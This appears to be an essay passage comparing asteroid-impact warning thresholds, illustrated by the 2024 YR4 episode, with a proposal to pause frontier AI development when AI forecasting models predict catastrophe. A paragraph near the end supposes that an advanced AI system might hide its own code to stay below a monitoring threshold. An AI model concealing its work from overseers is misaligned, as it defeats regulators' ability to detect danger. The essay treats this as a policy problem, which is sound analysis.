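SMPAG's *Recommended Criteria & Thresholds for Action for Potential NEO Impact Threat* describes the 1% threshold for warnings as a compromise between alarming people unnecessarily and telling them too late. SMPAG's members also wanted a number the public could understand. They set a higher threshold of 10% for planning on the ground because astronomers can by then identify the places the object might hit. They chose a size threshold of 20 metres because an object of about 18 metres had done surprising damage at Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013.

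The system was first used for real on 2024 YR4, an asteroid about 60 metres across that a telescope in Chile discovered on 27 December 2024. Three centres, one at NASA, one at the European Space Agency and one in Italy, separately calculated the chance that it would hit the Earth in December 2032. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025), a review for NASA, reports that their first estimates were about 0.05% and within 20% of one another. All three estimates passed 1% on 27 January. Two days later, with the estimate at 1.3%, the International Asteroid Warning Network (IAWN) notified the United Nations, which informed every member state. The Global Challenges Foundation says no asteroid had met the criteria before.

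The network also told people in its first notification that observations would continue until early April 2025 and resume in June 2028. At a meeting on 4 February, IAWN (2025) decided to send another notification if the probability rose above 10%, fell below 1%, or was still above 1% when the asteroid went out of view. According to a presentation at the meeting, the estimate would probably fall below 0.1% but could rise above 20%. It reached 3.1% on 18 February and dropped below 1% two days later. IAWN reported in its final notification that it was 0.004% by 23 February.

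It is normal for an asteroid's estimated impact probability to rise and then fall suddenly. Astronomers start with a long region of space where the asteroid might be on the day of the possible impact, and the Earth takes up a small part of it. As observations shrink the region, the Earth takes up a larger share of it, until the region no longer includes the Earth and the probability drops sharply. An alarm at 1.3% should prove false about 99 times in 100, so the false alarm over 2024 YR4 doesn't show that the forecasters made a mistake. False alarms are tolerable here because the first responses, a warning and some planning, cost very little.

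### A tripwire for AI development

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) proposes a trigger for a much more expensive response, a pause in a company's AI development. AI forecasting models would have access to the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company. They would continually estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one to twelve months if each company carried on with its plans. If the probability crossed a threshold, the company would have to pause development until the forecast risk of resuming had fallen for a fixed period.

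Many safety policies require action when an AI system shows a dangerous ability. Abaluck worries that the ability might appear too late to act on, or that nobody would have tested for it, and wants regulators to act on a forecast instead. Each forecast would be as specific as a betting contract. One example is the probability that an AI-assisted biological incident kills at least a million people by June 2029 if OpenAI releases a future model called GPT-7 without stronger safeguards. As in the asteroid calculations, the forecast leaves out the intervention it might trigger.

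Abaluck says that a 10% risk of extinction within a year would demand immediate action, but doesn't otherwise specify a threshold. Break-even analysis suggests that one threshold can't suit every disaster. If a pause cost $500 billion and halved the risk of a disaster, and each life were valued at $7 million, the pause would be worthwhile above a risk of about 0.4% for a disaster that would kill 33 million Americans, but only above about 14% for one that would kill one million people. SMPAG's thresholds account for severity by including the asteroid's size, and a threshold for AI would need to account for the number of deaths.

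Regulators would also need a rule for combining forecasts. Abaluck suggests that the headline figure might be the highest of the individual risks. Three unrelated dangers of 0.9% each would then stay below a 1% threshold, although their combined risk is about 2.7%. Errors in individual forecasting models could also cause false alarms. If any one of five models could trigger a pause, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly crossing the threshold in a given month, there would be a false alarm in 41% of months. Requiring at least three of the five to cross the threshold would reduce that to about 1%, unless their errors tended to coincide.

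They might well do so. The three asteroid centres could check one another because they applied well-tested physics to measurements from dozens of observatories. AI models trained on similar texts have no comparable way to check one another's estimates of the risk from AI. Abaluck would use models from different developers and first test them against human forecasters on more frequent events, such as security incidents, and on the performance of unreleased systems. AI forecasters have since roughly matched professionals on short-run questions, and access to companies' private research might put them ahead. Passing these tests would be a good reason to trust their forecasts of next month's security incidents, but a much weaker reason to trust their forecasts of extinction.

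Unlike an asteroid, a company or an advanced AI system might also change its behaviour to stay below the threshold. A company facing an expensive pause would have a strong motive to hide research, and an AI system might hide its own code. Abaluck proposes audits, severe penalties and keeping companies from knowing which models are watching them, but concedes that preventing all concealment by AI systems is probably impossible. A low forecast could therefore mean either that the company is safe or that it has successfully hidden the danger.

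The legitimacy argument also applies to this plan. To protect trade secrets, the public would see only the forecasting models' probabilities, and only regulators would see the reasons. By contrast, anyone with the right training can check an asteroid's orbit from published observations. If a company had to stop work because of a forecast whose reasons were secret, neither the company nor the government could explain the decision to the company's employees or customers.

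These problems are much less serious if crossing the first threshold triggers only a low-cost response. Regulators could respond to a forecast of 1% by sending in human inspectors and requiring more tests, and order a pause only if the inspectors found evidence that they could describe in public. Companies would then lose little from a false alarm, and regulators could find out how often the forecasts were right before relying on them for more drastic action. Governments would still have to agree on the thresholds before they knew which company would cross them first, as space agencies did in 2017, almost eight years before anyone had seen the asteroid 2024 YR4.
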